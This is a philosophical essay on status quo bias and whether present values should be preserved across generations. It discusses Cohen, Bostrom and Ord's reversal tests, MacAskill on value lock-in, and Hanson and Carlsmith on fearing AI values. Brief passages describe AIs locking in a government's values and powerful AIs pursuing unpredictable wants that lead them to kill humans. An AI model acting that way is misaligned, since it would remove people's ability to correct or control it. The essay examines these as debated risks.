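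Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises a related problem. Suppose existing values get a 20% bonus, and people whose values are worth 100 can change to values worth 115 or 125. They should choose 125, since 115 is not enough to justify a change. But if they choose 115 by mistake, their new values count as 138, and they no longer have sufficient reason to move to 125. Bader also notes that people would judge a change differently after making it, because the replacement would then have the bonus too. He doubts that adding extra value to existing things can capture what Cohen cared about, and thinks it more promising to say that they have a status we should respect.

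The attachment account avoids some of this, because people take time to become attached to new values. But it makes the bonus less important in the long run, because the pain of losing an old attachment comes from the transition and passes.

### Would conservatism have protected slavery?

Cohen's principle covers only good things, so it gives no support to preserving slavery. Nebel similarly denies that the Nazi Party has any claim to be preserved, however good survival would be for the party. But good and bad things often come together, as slavery and the pyramids did in ancient Egypt. Nebel thinks that in most such cases the injustice matters more, and that people who do what they ought to may still have something to regret.

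A Virginian slaveholder would have rejected this description of his society, because he believed its values were good. Had he read Cohen, he would probably have applied the principle to those values and demanded that a society without slavery be *much* better before he agreed to abolition. A bonus for existing values thus makes moral mistakes harder to correct, because people who make them give the bonus to the wrong things. We presumably make some such mistakes ourselves without knowing which they are. It is safer to be conservative about languages, festivals and music than about who has rights, since a mistake about music does little harm to anyone else.

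One might try to correct for this with an equal bias *against* existing bad things. Bader shows that this could lead people to adopt a series of worse institutions. Suppose a bad institution is worth −100 but counts as −120 because it exists. An alternative worth −110 then looks like an improvement. Once people have adopted it, it counts as −132, so another worth −121 looks better still. After ten such steps, the institution would be worth about −259. A conservative can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but Bader asks what justifies treating good and bad things differently.

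Quigley accepts that people can be attached to bad things, and he thinks the pain of losing them is a real harm even when justice requires the loss. He thinks such attachments are usually open to criticism, but some people are merely unlucky, such as someone who grew fond of a suburban way of life when nobody had reason to object to it and later learned that it contributes to climate change and inequality. Quigley's view gives a reason to help such people adapt. It would also give some weight to the distress of slaveholders, but the suffering of the people they enslaved would far outweigh it.

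### People who are not yet born

Most of the people whose values we might want to preserve do not exist yet. Pugh and colleagues see this as a difficulty for Cohen's hope that human nature will stay as it is. Unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing, a reason to cherish what exists applies only to changes in people who already exist. A tradition avoids this difficulty more easily, because it can exist now and continue long after its present members have died.

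If attachment is what matters, our descendants have the stronger claim. They will be attached to the values they grew up with, as we are to ours. Gradual change would spare nearly everyone the pain of losing a value they had lived by. But if we forced our values on people who already had others, we would cause the harm Quigley describes.

Another limit, which Bader points out, is that the bias favours present values only if we could keep them. Cohen accepted that we should respect things that will exist in the future as well as things that exist now, provided they will exist whatever we do. So if other values are bound to replace ours, the bias applies equally to both, and we have no special reason to regret the change.

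Other philosophers think that our present attachments give us reasons to care about distant people. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that people who value things want them to last, so they have reason to hope that humanity will survive and flourish. In *The Shape of History*, Masny compares a history that gets better with one that gets worse because the same good and bad periods come in reverse order. Masny thinks the two histories would be equally good if each generation vanished before the next was born and only the weather made some luckier than others. The order matters when it affects whether people pass on important traditions, works of art or relations of equality.

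These arguments support a wish that future people will look after some of what we value, which they could do without sharing our values in general. Nebel does not value opera or Slavic literature himself, but he thinks he has some reason to prevent their destruction. Our descendants could have the same sort of reason to look after our cathedrals without believing in any god. This would satisfy an art historian but not a worshipper, who wants people to go on praying there. Her wish depends on what future people believe and care about, and her attachment to her faith would not give them a reason to believe it.

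## Which is the status quo, today's values or their free change?

Cohen's principle favours what exists now, and the reversal test challenges people who would keep a parameter where it is. Both assume we know what leaving things as they are would involve. With values this is unclear, because they have always changed. Somebody would have to intervene to keep them as they are now, since they will go on changing if nobody does.

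The status quo can mean the present *level* of a parameter or its *default*, which is whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are the same for a statue, which stays as it is if people leave it alone, but they differ for a growing child. A drug that stopped a ten-year-old from growing would keep her at her present height, yet her parents would hardly call that leaving her as she is. Values also change if nobody intervenes, so people who would halt the change and people who would let it continue can each claim to defend the status quo and accuse the other of a bias towards it.

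The default is also harder to identify for values than for a child's height. Parents, schools and churches already work hard to pass on their values, and if they all stopped, values would probably change much faster. So the default has to be that people carry on roughly as they do now, not that they stop trying to influence each other, and that values change partly because of their efforts and partly in spite of them.

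### Do people prefer the present state, or doing nothing?

In most experiments on status quo bias, people keep what they have by doing nothing, so their choices don't show whether they like the present state or dislike acting. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, the psychologists Ritov and Baron separated the two by describing situations that would change unless someone acted. People still preferred inaction, even when it meant losing the status quo. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by action.

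If a dislike of acting were the only cause of status quo bias, the bias would make people *less* inclined to preserve their values, because keeping values at their present level for 300 years would take constant effort, while letting them drift would take none.

But there seems to be a separate attachment to the present state. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people favoured the status quo to some extent whether or not keeping it required action. They add that Schweitzer found the same preference when people could not choose to do nothing. For values, the two tendencies conflict, and none of these experiments shows which would be stronger.

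People can be strongly reluctant to act, even to prevent a greater harm. Baron and Ritov describe an earlier study in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying of flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might itself kill some children. Most people would accept the vaccine only if it was clearly less dangerous than the flu, and on average these people tolerated a vaccine risk of about 5 in 10,000. People who felt the same about values might reject a school programme that would do six units of harm, even if it would prevent a drift in values that would do ten.

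### Trust in the next generation

In *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (2020) expects that values would drift more slowly if medicine could stop people ageing, because the same people would run institutions for longer. A reader writing as MichaelStJules thought this would be bad, since much moral progress happens when people with wrong views die.

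Barnett replied that people may trust this process because of status quo bias. The old have died and left the world to the young for millions of years, so it seems natural for this to continue. He doubted that the process reliably improves anyone's values, and pointed out that people who disagree with their elders now will probably disagree with the young when they are old.

Barnett alleges a bias towards the default, and we can examine this charge by applying the reversal test to the speed of turnover. A reader of another forum post, *against immortality*, applied similar reasoning to the length of life. He said that if nobody should press a button that lengthens lives or one that shortens them, we need an explanation of why people now live for exactly the right length of time.

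In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, an eighth of the people die each decade. If everyone lived to 160, only a sixteenth would. Someone who thinks this slower turnover would be bad for a society's values should say whether faster turnover would be good for those values. Hardly anyone would want people to die younger, because early death is terrible in itself, so it would be fairer to ask whether judges and senators should retire a few years earlier, or whether the voting age should fall. A person who favours such reforms wants faster turnover in positions of influence, and so passes the reversal test.

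MichaelStJules also gave a reason for turnover that doesn't depend on its being natural, namely that younger people can examine their elders' views, and the alternatives, with less attachment. If so, some turnover is useful, though not necessarily at the present rate. Barnett cites evidence that normal changes in the ageing brain can make people more prejudiced. A treatment that prevented those changes might therefore reduce the need for turnover.

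Another reader, Stefan Schubert, quoted an analysis of eight questions on which public opinion had moved. On six of them, the replacement of older people by younger ones explained more of the movement than people changing their minds did, and on average its effect was about twice as large. If replacement accounts for two thirds of all change, halving its rate would slow change by a third. These figures concern only the speed of change, so they don't show whether slower change would be better.

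Four years later Barnett suspected other people of the opposite bias. In a post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he asked why so few effective altruists want to speed up AI development. One of his guesses was that they assume large changes are generally bad. Some might argue that delay keeps options open, but he thought the same argument would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution. One reader replied that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible, so it is valuable to have time to learn about AI first. Another said that caution might still have been right before the industrial revolution, even though it went well.

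Barnett's two suspicions are consistent. In 2020 he thought people were too fond of a familiar process, and in 2024 he thought they were too fond of a familiar state of the world. But if the charge of status quo bias applies to both people who accept change and people who resist it, it can't settle the dispute between them.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a second test that uses both meanings of the status quo. They imagine that a chemical that will cause mild brain damage has got into the water supply, and nobody can remove it or find other water. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to make up for the damage. They say that we should surely use it.

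Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. People will recover from the brain damage but keep the benefit of the therapy, so they will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. To stay at the old level, they would have to poison the water deliberately or undergo brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise here, it would also have been good to use the therapy if there had never been any poison, because the result would be the same.

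In general form, the *double reversal test* applies to someone who thinks that raising and lowering a parameter would both be bad. It has three steps:

1. Suppose some natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to intervene to keep it where it is?
2. If so, suppose that the natural factor is later about to vanish. Would it be good to reverse the intervention?
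3. If not, there is a strong case for making the intervention even without the natural factor.

People who use the therapy interfere with the default to keep intelligence at its present level. When they later refuse to poison the water, they accept the default and let the level change. Neither attachment to the present level nor attachment to the default can explain both decisions on its own.

The simple reversal test leaves room for replies about risk and the burdens of transition. According to Bostrom and Ord, a person who decides not to poison the water has already taken these into account. If a rise in intelligence would disrupt schools and families, for example, it would presumably do so after the poison vanished too. They acknowledge that people might by then be used to the therapy and so find the rise less upsetting, but think this could hardly be decisive.

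The test doesn't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord saw no benefit in making everyone taller. They think that if something were causing average height to fall, we might reasonably use growth hormone to prevent the fall, then stop using it when the cause disappeared so that people did not become taller than before.

### A double reversal test for values

Suppose people in some country would, on average, give 10 per cent of a windfall to strangers in need. A new kind of entertainment becomes so absorbing that people lose touch with everyone outside their own circle, and the figure is about to fall to 7. Schools respond with lessons that bring children into regular contact with strangers, which keeps the figure at 10. Decades later, people are about to give up the entertainment. Parents now pass on the habits they learned at school, so the figure will rise to 13 even if the lessons stop.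 To keep it at 10, schools would have to teach children to care less about strangers.

Most people would probably refuse to do this. If they also think that raising concern for strangers today would be bad, the double reversal test gives them a reason to reconsider.

The inference is less straightforward than for intelligence, because the judges are deciding about their own standard of evaluation. When they decide whether to undo the effect of the schooling, the rise has not yet happened. The lessons have kept their concern for strangers at 10, so they hold today's values. If they judged future values only by distance from their own, they would score 13 at −9 and 10 at 0, and they would undo the schooling.

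Someone who would undo the rise in concern is therefore consistent, and the test gives us no new reason to suspect bias. Someone who would let concern rise must be using a different standard. She may be like Giang, who wished he valued seriousness less than he did. Many people think they ought to care more about strangers than they do, and the case may reveal this belief when a direct question about raising concern does not.

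People's answers would depend on when they were asked. Once the figure had reached 13, the same people would judge by their new values and refuse to go back. They would refuse just as firmly if the change had made them crueller, provided they judged by their own values, so their refusal would not be evidence that the change was good.

People might also let concern rise because they dislike interfering, as the subjects in Ritov and Baron's experiments did. Or they might think it wrong to teach children to be callous, whatever the consequences. Reversing the case can test for the dislike of interfering. Suppose the entertainment would have raised the figure to 13, but lessons in looking after oneself kept it at 10. When the entertainment disappears, the figure will fall to 7. Someone who merely dislikes interfering will let it fall, while someone who wants more concern for strangers will try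 to prevent the fall, even though she accepted the rise in the original case.

The answer may differ for another value. Suppose that when people think an official's order is mistaken, they obey it in 40 per cent of cases. A new technology threatens to reduce this to 30 per cent, but schooling keeps it at 40, and the technology is about to disappear.

| | Concern for strangers | Deference to authority |
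|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 40% |
| With the technology alone | 7% | 30% |
| With the technology and schooling | 10% | 40% |
| After the technology disappears | 13% | 50% |
| Would most people undo the schooling? | Probably not | Perhaps |

Many people in a liberal country would be uneasy about a generation that obeyed half of all mistaken orders. They might want schools to teach children to question officials more, even though they had welcomed the earlier lessons in obedience. Few people wish they were more obedient, but many wish they were more generous, so people are more likely to think today's level of generosity is too low than to think the same of deference. Others would be glad to see deference fall to 30 and would never have started the lessons. The double reversal test doesn't apply to them, but they pass the simple reversal test because they favour a decrease.

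Suppose a person gave the first answer about strangers and the second about authority. She would not be generally attached to present levels, because she would let concern for strangers rise, or to the default, because she would intervene over deference to authority.

### How much control should we have over later values?

People who accept that values change may still object to anyone controlling it. One can ask them whether less control would be better, as Bostrom and Ord ask critics of parental influence. Parents already affect what their children are like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet, embryo screening and upbringing.

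Sandel's view may pass the test. His essay *The Case Against Perfection*, published in The Atlantic in 2004, explains why he wants less control. He criticises parents who push their children to become sporting champions or manage every detail of their school careers. He says this "hyperparenting" already shows an excess of mastery, and that genetic enhancement is similar in spirit. But he thinks parents should still shape their children, since they have a duty to help them develop their talents. He borrows a distinction from the theologian William F. May between love that accepts a child as she is and love that tries to improve her. Parents need both, because trying to improve a child without accepting her leads to badgering, while acceptance alone leads to neglect. Sandel's ideal is therefore between no control and the amount that ambitious parents now exercise.

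Sandel writes mainly about talents, but the same question applies to values. Would it be better if people today had less influence over the values of their descendants? An atheist who thinks parents should not raise their children in a religion might say yes, and so might a lawyer who wants to make it easier to amend a constitution. Both can oppose new methods of shaping people's values without suspicion of status quo bias. Other people want to move control from one group to another. For example, a father may think schools have too much influence and parents too little, and a question about control in general would misrepresent his view.

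Someone who thinks the present amount of control is right might say that it lets each generation pass on what it has learned but leaves the next one free to disagree. Like Tomas's appeal to balance, this would still be true if parents and schools had slightly more or slightly less influence.

A small change in influence over one generation can also become a large change over many. Suppose people today raise some value by 10 points, and each later generation inherits 80 per cent of the remaining difference. After ten generations, or about 300 years, 1.1 points will remain. At 85 per cent, 2.0 points would remain, and at 75 per cent, only 0.6. A parent might welcome slightly more influence over her own children and still worry about its effect over several centuries. If each generation inherited the whole difference, it would never fade, which would be close to value lock-in.

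### Has humanity ever controlled its future?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questions the common fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future. He argues that people have had very little control over how the world changes over long periods. He says nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. He allows that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. But he thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

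If Garfinkel is right, a person who opposes control over distant generations is defending the way things have always been. Asking her whether she wants even less control would make little sense, because we have hardly any to give up. Since the present amount is at the low end of the range, it would not be a great coincidence if it were also the best. But she still has to explain why no control is better than a little.

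Garfinkel suggests three clearer versions of the fear. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their lives and surroundings. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating well and making some of its choices permanent. He adds that missing this chance would be bad only if the people who took control would choose a better future than the default. Another forum member replied that humanity could lose the *potential* to control its future even if it has never had that control.

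Garfinkel also distinguishes whether the future will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. Hunter-gatherers might have hated the farming societies that followed, but they had no real say in whether those societies arose. He thinks technological and economic change, more than random drift in values, has driven history over long periods, and that many values changed as a result. The default for values therefore depends on the default for technology. Someone who says values should be free to change as they always have must decide whether she means at the pace of the Stone Age or of the last two centuries.

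### Is fear of AI mostly fear of change?

Hanson has long argued that people who fear the values of future AIs are largely afraid of change itself. In a 2012 comment on an essay about an "intelligence explosion", he observed that change has been speeding up while lifetimes have stayed the same or lengthened. People therefore see values change more than their ancestors did, and older generations conflict with younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike.

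*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) adds that AIs should count as our descendants because we are giving them much of our culture, including humour, friendship, law and a love of liberty. It argues that we fear them because we evolved to fear strange and powerful rivals. It compares this fear to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those on the ground. Once both groups exist, each may have reason to favour itself, but before then the people in space are only some of our possible descendants.

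Hanson (2025) develops the charge in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In his summary, they argue that we can't predict much about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how training or evolution produced it. Nobody could have predicted that humans would like ice cream or use contraception, for example. So we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, and most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. They add that minds that feel joy or have other value are rare, so the AIs that replaced us would probably have little value.

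Hanson objects that this argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection. We could call a small group of future creatures "us" and the much larger rest "them". If we can't predict what the larger group will want, the same reasoning implies that it will kill the smaller one. We would then have to prevent any large population of changed descendants, whether human or artificial.

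Some people answer that AI might change faster. Hanson replies that human culture also changes quickly, and that he sees no reason to measure speed by the clock rather than by how much the creatures concerned experience. Others say human desires are less pliable than AI desires, but he thinks culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about later desires, and that we can influence future minds only at the start. Falk Lieder, a commenter on a forum copy of the review, supports the doubt about training. He argues that a taste for ice cream *was* predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as food, and something new could easily set them off.

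Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much human descendants will inherit from us that AIs will not. Garfinkel thinks that human biology creates at least a strong tendency towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share it. If so, someone can consistently fear AIs more than distant human generations. But Hanson is right that this person needs some such explanation. Someone who would accept a change in values from grandchildren but reject an equally large one from machines, merely because values usually change through grandchildren, is biased towards the default. If AIs might kill people who are alive now, that would be a separate reason to fear them, however their values compared with those of our descendants.

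Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson has noticed something important but draws the wrong conclusion. He doubts that AIs will have values like ours just because companies train them to fit into a human economy, or that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the physical power. He finds the comparison with human descendants more interesting, and accepts Hanson's view of them for the sake of argument. If human values would drift even without AI until our descendants created a world we would find worthless, however long we reflected on it, then anyone who cares whether the future is good would have a reason to exert *more* influence over it, rather than become more relaxed about AI.

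On this view, neither today's values nor their free change has special authority. Carlsmith says that people can prevent a bad future without freezing their present opinions, since they would want to leave room for moral progress that they would approve of on reflection. That is a reason to let today's values change when the change leads somewhere better, and to interfere when it leads somewhere bad.

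Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make our values more like theirs. Carlsmith replies that we should ask whether the Greeks would have been glad too, on reflection, as Aristotle might have been if someone had convinced him that slavery was wrong.

Being glad of our values is poor evidence that they are good, because almost everyone is glad of their own. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. Hanson can't easily reply that earlier people would have accepted our values on reflection, because he thinks that reasoning had little to do with past changes in values. If they would have been horrified by our values even after full reflection, their failure to control us was a loss by their standards, and we have no obvious reason to copy it.

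Hanson sometimes describes the control of future values as brainwashing. Carlsmith answers with an example in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. This answer works well for choices about which people or minds will exist, but most influence on later values comes from teaching children who already exist. Carlsmith similarly concedes that ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​‌‌current AI training raises what he thinks are more serious worries about brainwashing, because developers change a system's values during training instead of creating a finished mind from scratch.

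His reply is also conditional, since people have a reason to exert more influence only if drift would lead somewhere they would reject on reflection and their influence would improve matters. A government that tried to prevent bad drift might impose its own mistakes on everyone. Carlsmith says he still feels uncomfortable about trying to control future people's values, and thinks we should take that discomfort seriously. Some of it may be the same reluctance that makes some parents refuse a vaccine less dangerous than the disease. They would blame themselves if the vaccine killed their child, and a generation would probably blame itself more for teaching its descendants the wrong values than for letting their values drift.

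## Is it better to preserve how values change than what they are?

People who want to leave room for moral progress can't simply list the values that future people should hold, because they don't know what that progress will be. They can instead try to preserve the conditions in which people revise their values well, and let the values change. These conditions usually include open argument, good evidence, a variety of ways of life to compare and the power to reverse mistakes. In a Prospect review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the reviewer calls the principles behind such a society "meta-values" and prefers them to relying entirely on one view of politics, sex or religion.

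If Maria took this middle position, she would ask whether people in three centuries will be able to hear the case for lowering family partiality from ten to nine, see how that has worked elsewhere and go back if it turns out badly. She would no longer ask whether they will still put it at ten. By the standard of reflective endorsement, a fall to nine would be progress if she would come to approve of it, even if she dislikes the idea now. It would be a loss if people had reached nine only because employers had spent decades advertising against family visits.

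The view that we should preserve how values change, rather than the values themselves, seems to escape the charge of status quo bias, because someone who holds it can expect many of her present values to turn out to be mistaken. She needn't think the conditions under which values now change are ideal either. Most supporters think people argue and know too little. They would welcome better conditions and object to worse ones, so they pass the reversal test.

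Preserving how values change also seems to avoid the danger of random drift, since it favours only changes that people have reason to make. Better conditions should make such changes more common, though nobody knows how much moral reasoning contributes to changes in values now.

### MacAskill's case against early lock-in

MacAskill wants to leave values open largely because he thinks ours depend on accidents of history. In *Will MacAskill*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, we would now be glad of the "moral progress" that followed. He concludes that we are probably very far from the moral truth. People can reach a good view by luck, so his conclusion doesn't quite follow, but the role of accident is a reason not to make our values permanent.

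The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, saw a danger in leaving values open to change. If they change at random and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years would probably make them worse. MacAskill thinks our values are better than history would produce on average, and mentions the abolition of slavery, feminism and democracy. But he denies that moral change is entirely random. He thinks good arguments influence what people believe, though only weakly, and he wants to give those arguments time to work before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

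Values have always changed, but MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that AI could make it possible to fix them. People who wanted to control the future have always died, and could not choose precisely what their successors would want. He thinks AI could remove both limits. A world government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, store copies in several places and consult the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. It would not need to be able to do this from the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Seven such periods, each twice as long as the one before, would total 1,270 years.

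In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural life span, and their values often change. An AI's values might be more stable than a city's if its keepers could compare it with a stored original, but they would first have to make it follow the constitution.

Anyone confident of their values has a motive to lock them in. A liberal may fear that fascists will one day take over, and a fascist may fear the same of liberals, so each may want to act first. MacAskill, quoted by the philosopher Eric Schliesser in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), thinks that if everyone could see that lock-in was impossible, nobody would need to hurry, and rivals would be less tempted to neglect safety or use force. If some lock-in is bound to happen, he would rather it favoured open-minded values than narrow ones.

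Waiting also has risks. Suppose people are 60 per cent confident that their values are right, and that a future run on the wrong values would be worth nothing. Locking in their values now would give them, on average, 60 per cent of the value of the best outcome. If a century of reflection would raise their chance of choosing correctly to 80 per cent, they should wait as long as the risk that someone locks in bad values in the meantime is below 25 per cent. If reflection would raise their chance only to 65 per cent, they should wait only if that risk is below about 8 per cent.

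MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a good society would be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) generalises the idea. A viatopia, in MacAskill's sense, is a society on track for an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. In the same way, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can get an education that keeps many careers open. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with designing a perfect society, which has a poor record, and with Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the piecemeal approach would fail during a transition to superintelligent AI, because many huge problems would arise at once and people would need some way to choose between them.

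However, people may have to lock in some institutions to keep values open. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". He suggests, for example, international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops a firm from dominating a market. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to limit competition between countries could just as easily make its own values permanent. In the example above, the guardians of the long reflection might create much of the 25 per cent risk. Forethought's *better futures* series lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A treaty that lapses after 20 years unless its members renew it would give guardians less power, if they let it lapse.

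### Would free reflection lead to agreement?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that open reflection will lead everyone to roughly the same values, though people who trust it often assume so. They ask whether, under good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the considerable agreement among people today is weak evidence that people will agree later. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, but people with plenty of both would still have to decide what to do with them. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president reported a revelation and the church gave up the practice.

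Their third reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. If two people leave the same spot and each walks 10 metres in a random direction, they will end up about 13 metres apart on average. If they each walk 100 miles, the average will be about 127 miles. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws them in the same direction. If both were walking towards the same distant hill, they would meet there however long the walk.

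Such a hill would exist if some moral views were objectively correct and people could recognise them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct view might strike most people as so strange that they would not want to follow it. If there are no objective moral truths, and the right values for each person are those she would reach by ideal reflection, they see little reason to expect different people to reach the same values. People could disagree about how much to trust their first reactions, how much to value simple principles and how far they were willing to move from their starting point.

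Many people might not want to follow their own reflection either. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that after years of moral thought he would no longer feel able to favour her over a stranger in need. He would probably still buy the present. Ordinary people may therefore give less weight than philosophers do to what they would endorse on reflection.

This weakens the middle position as a way to get a future that is good by our standards. Maria's descendants might reflect under excellent conditions and endorse values that she would reject after reflecting just as well. She could still favour those conditions out of respect for her descendants, or because she thinks every alternative is worse.

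### Compromise between different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. A millionaire who wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because few other people care as much. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, he can agree to recycle in exchange for her no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

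People with very different values can sometimes satisfy them with the same resources. Suppose two groups have equal resources, and one values only happiness while the other values only wisdom. If they live apart, each gets 50 per cent of what it could have had with all the resources. If they build a society whose members are both happy and wise, each might get 90 per cent. Two groups who want to devote the world to worshipping different gods have no such option, although their values look more alike. The fear that future values will differ from ours is therefore too simple, because descendants with strange but modest wants could leave more room for what we care about than descendants who share our aims but disagree about one essential detail.

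Threats can seriously obstruct trade. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value if bad things matter more than good ones. Trade also works badly if a majority can ban things that only a minority values, or if so few people have power that some views have nobody to bargain for them. MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value. After considering these arguments, he puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent.

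Trade is also limited as a way of preserving values because we can't bargain with people who will live in 300 years. We can only help ensure that those who share some of our values have something to bargain with.

### Technology that changes values directly

At present each generation is born with much the same dispositions as the last, which probably limits how far values can drift. Some writers on AI expect this limit to disappear, because superintelligent systems could tailor persuasion to each individual, and drugs, genetic engineering or brain implants could change what people want. An AI might do what people want while also influencing what they want next.

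Freezing today's values would be a bad response because people would have to apply them to conditions they weren't designed for. Letting values change chaotically could be just as bad, and they might eventually settle into a set that is very hard to leave. On this argument, values should change only for good reasons, preferably ones that earlier people would accept on reflection.

Approval at each step is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose each generation would, on reflection, accept a change of up to 3 points in some value. After 20 generations the value could have moved by 60 points, with each generation approving its own step, and the first generation would be horrified by the result. If the first generation had a permanent veto, the value could never move more than 3 points from where it began, which is close to lock-in. A better rule might allow a change only if the first generation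 would approve of it *after learning what later generations had learned*. That would permit a large change based on discoveries but not one based on a series of alterations to people's tastes. However, whoever applied the rule would have to tell these two kinds of change apart, and their own tastes might have been altered too.

Existing AI may already be making people's ideas more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. It reports sudden and lasting falls in diversity after the release of new GPT models. These falls fit the hypothesis, but they could also reflect changes in who uses the models and for what. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes evidence that when writers get ideas from a language model, their stories are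 individually more creative but more similar as a group. Similar stories don't show that people have similar values, but if everyone consults the same few models about moral questions, people will have fewer alternatives to compare.

An AI that simply follows people's preferences could also entrench bad values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that in societies with little trust and exploitative institutions, people may come to see nepotism as moral and corruption as prudent. An obliging AI would supply fluent arguments for these attitudes, which help keep the institutions going. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that whatever values people write into AI now, they will leave out some that they later recognise as important, such as concern for digital minds.

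### How fast should values change?

Someone who wants to preserve the process by which values change must also have a view about its speed. If she thinks slower change would leave people with outdated values and faster change would make them lose good ones, she must explain why the present speed is right to pass the reversal test.

A simple model explains why the best speed might lie somewhere in the middle. Suppose the best level of some value shifts at random each generation as circumstances change, and that the square of the shift averages 1. Each generation tries to judge where the best level now is, with an error whose square averages 6. It then moves a fraction *k* of the way from the level it inherited to the level it judges best. In the long run, the mean squared distance between the society's level and the best level is

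((1 − *k*)² + 6*k*²) / (1 − (1 − *k*)²)

| Fraction moved each generation | Mean squared distance from the best level |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 |

A society can change too slowly to keep up with events, or so fast that it adopts each generation's mistakes. The best speed is a third of the way each generation. But people in a society that moved a fifth or half of the way could defend their speed by the same argument. Speeds near the best one also work almost as well, so a person who strongly objects to both slightly faster and slightly slower change needs another reason.

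The best speed depends on the size of both the shifts and the errors. If the squared shifts averaged 3 instead of 1, the best fraction would rise to a half. MacAskill makes a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast when Patel asks whether we should defer more to tradition. He says that following other people without understanding why works well when little changes, as it did for hunter-gatherers. Now that so much changes quickly, he thinks people should work more out from first principles. A traditionalist could answer that rapid change also makes it harder to judge what is best. If the squared errors tripled as well, from 6 to 18, the best fraction would fall back to a third.

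No obvious process has adjusted the speed at which values change to suit these conditions. That speed depends on schooling, wealth, lifespan and much else, most of which people have changed for other reasons. A supporter of the middle position would do better not to defend the present speed. She could, for example, want technology to advance more slowly and moral debate to move faster, so that people had more time to think about each new problem. *Better futures* also lists slowing an "intelligence explosion", very rapid growth in AI's abilities, as a way to keep options open. Someone who favours such a change passes the reversal test, though she still has to show that the change would help.

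### Are ways of reflecting inherited too?

Maria used her own figure for family partiality to judge other figures. People may likewise judge other ways of reflecting by their own, which they also learned from parents and schools. A woman from a university town will probably trust debate and evidence, while a man from a devout village may think people should settle hard questions by prayer or by asking their elders. Each could use their own method to judge both, and prefer it. If so, preserving how values change raises the same problem as preserving the values themselves.

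Schliesser makes a political version of this objection. He argues that preserving a plurality of values differs from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating closed-minded people who are averse to moral risks. He points out that neither the living nor the unborn have authorised anyone to legislate for humanity, and he expects many people to find the "progress" MacAskill promotes repugnant. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* connects MacAskill's exploratory world with liberal institutions, and people who reject liberalism have little reason to regard those institutions as neutral.

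In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser says that people who value cultural diversity should think about the institutions that sustain it. This partly answers his own objection. Laws that let the town and the village live side by side would preserve both methods without requiring the villagers to become open-minded. But lawmakers would have to decide whether a child may leave the village, and the two groups would probably disagree about that.

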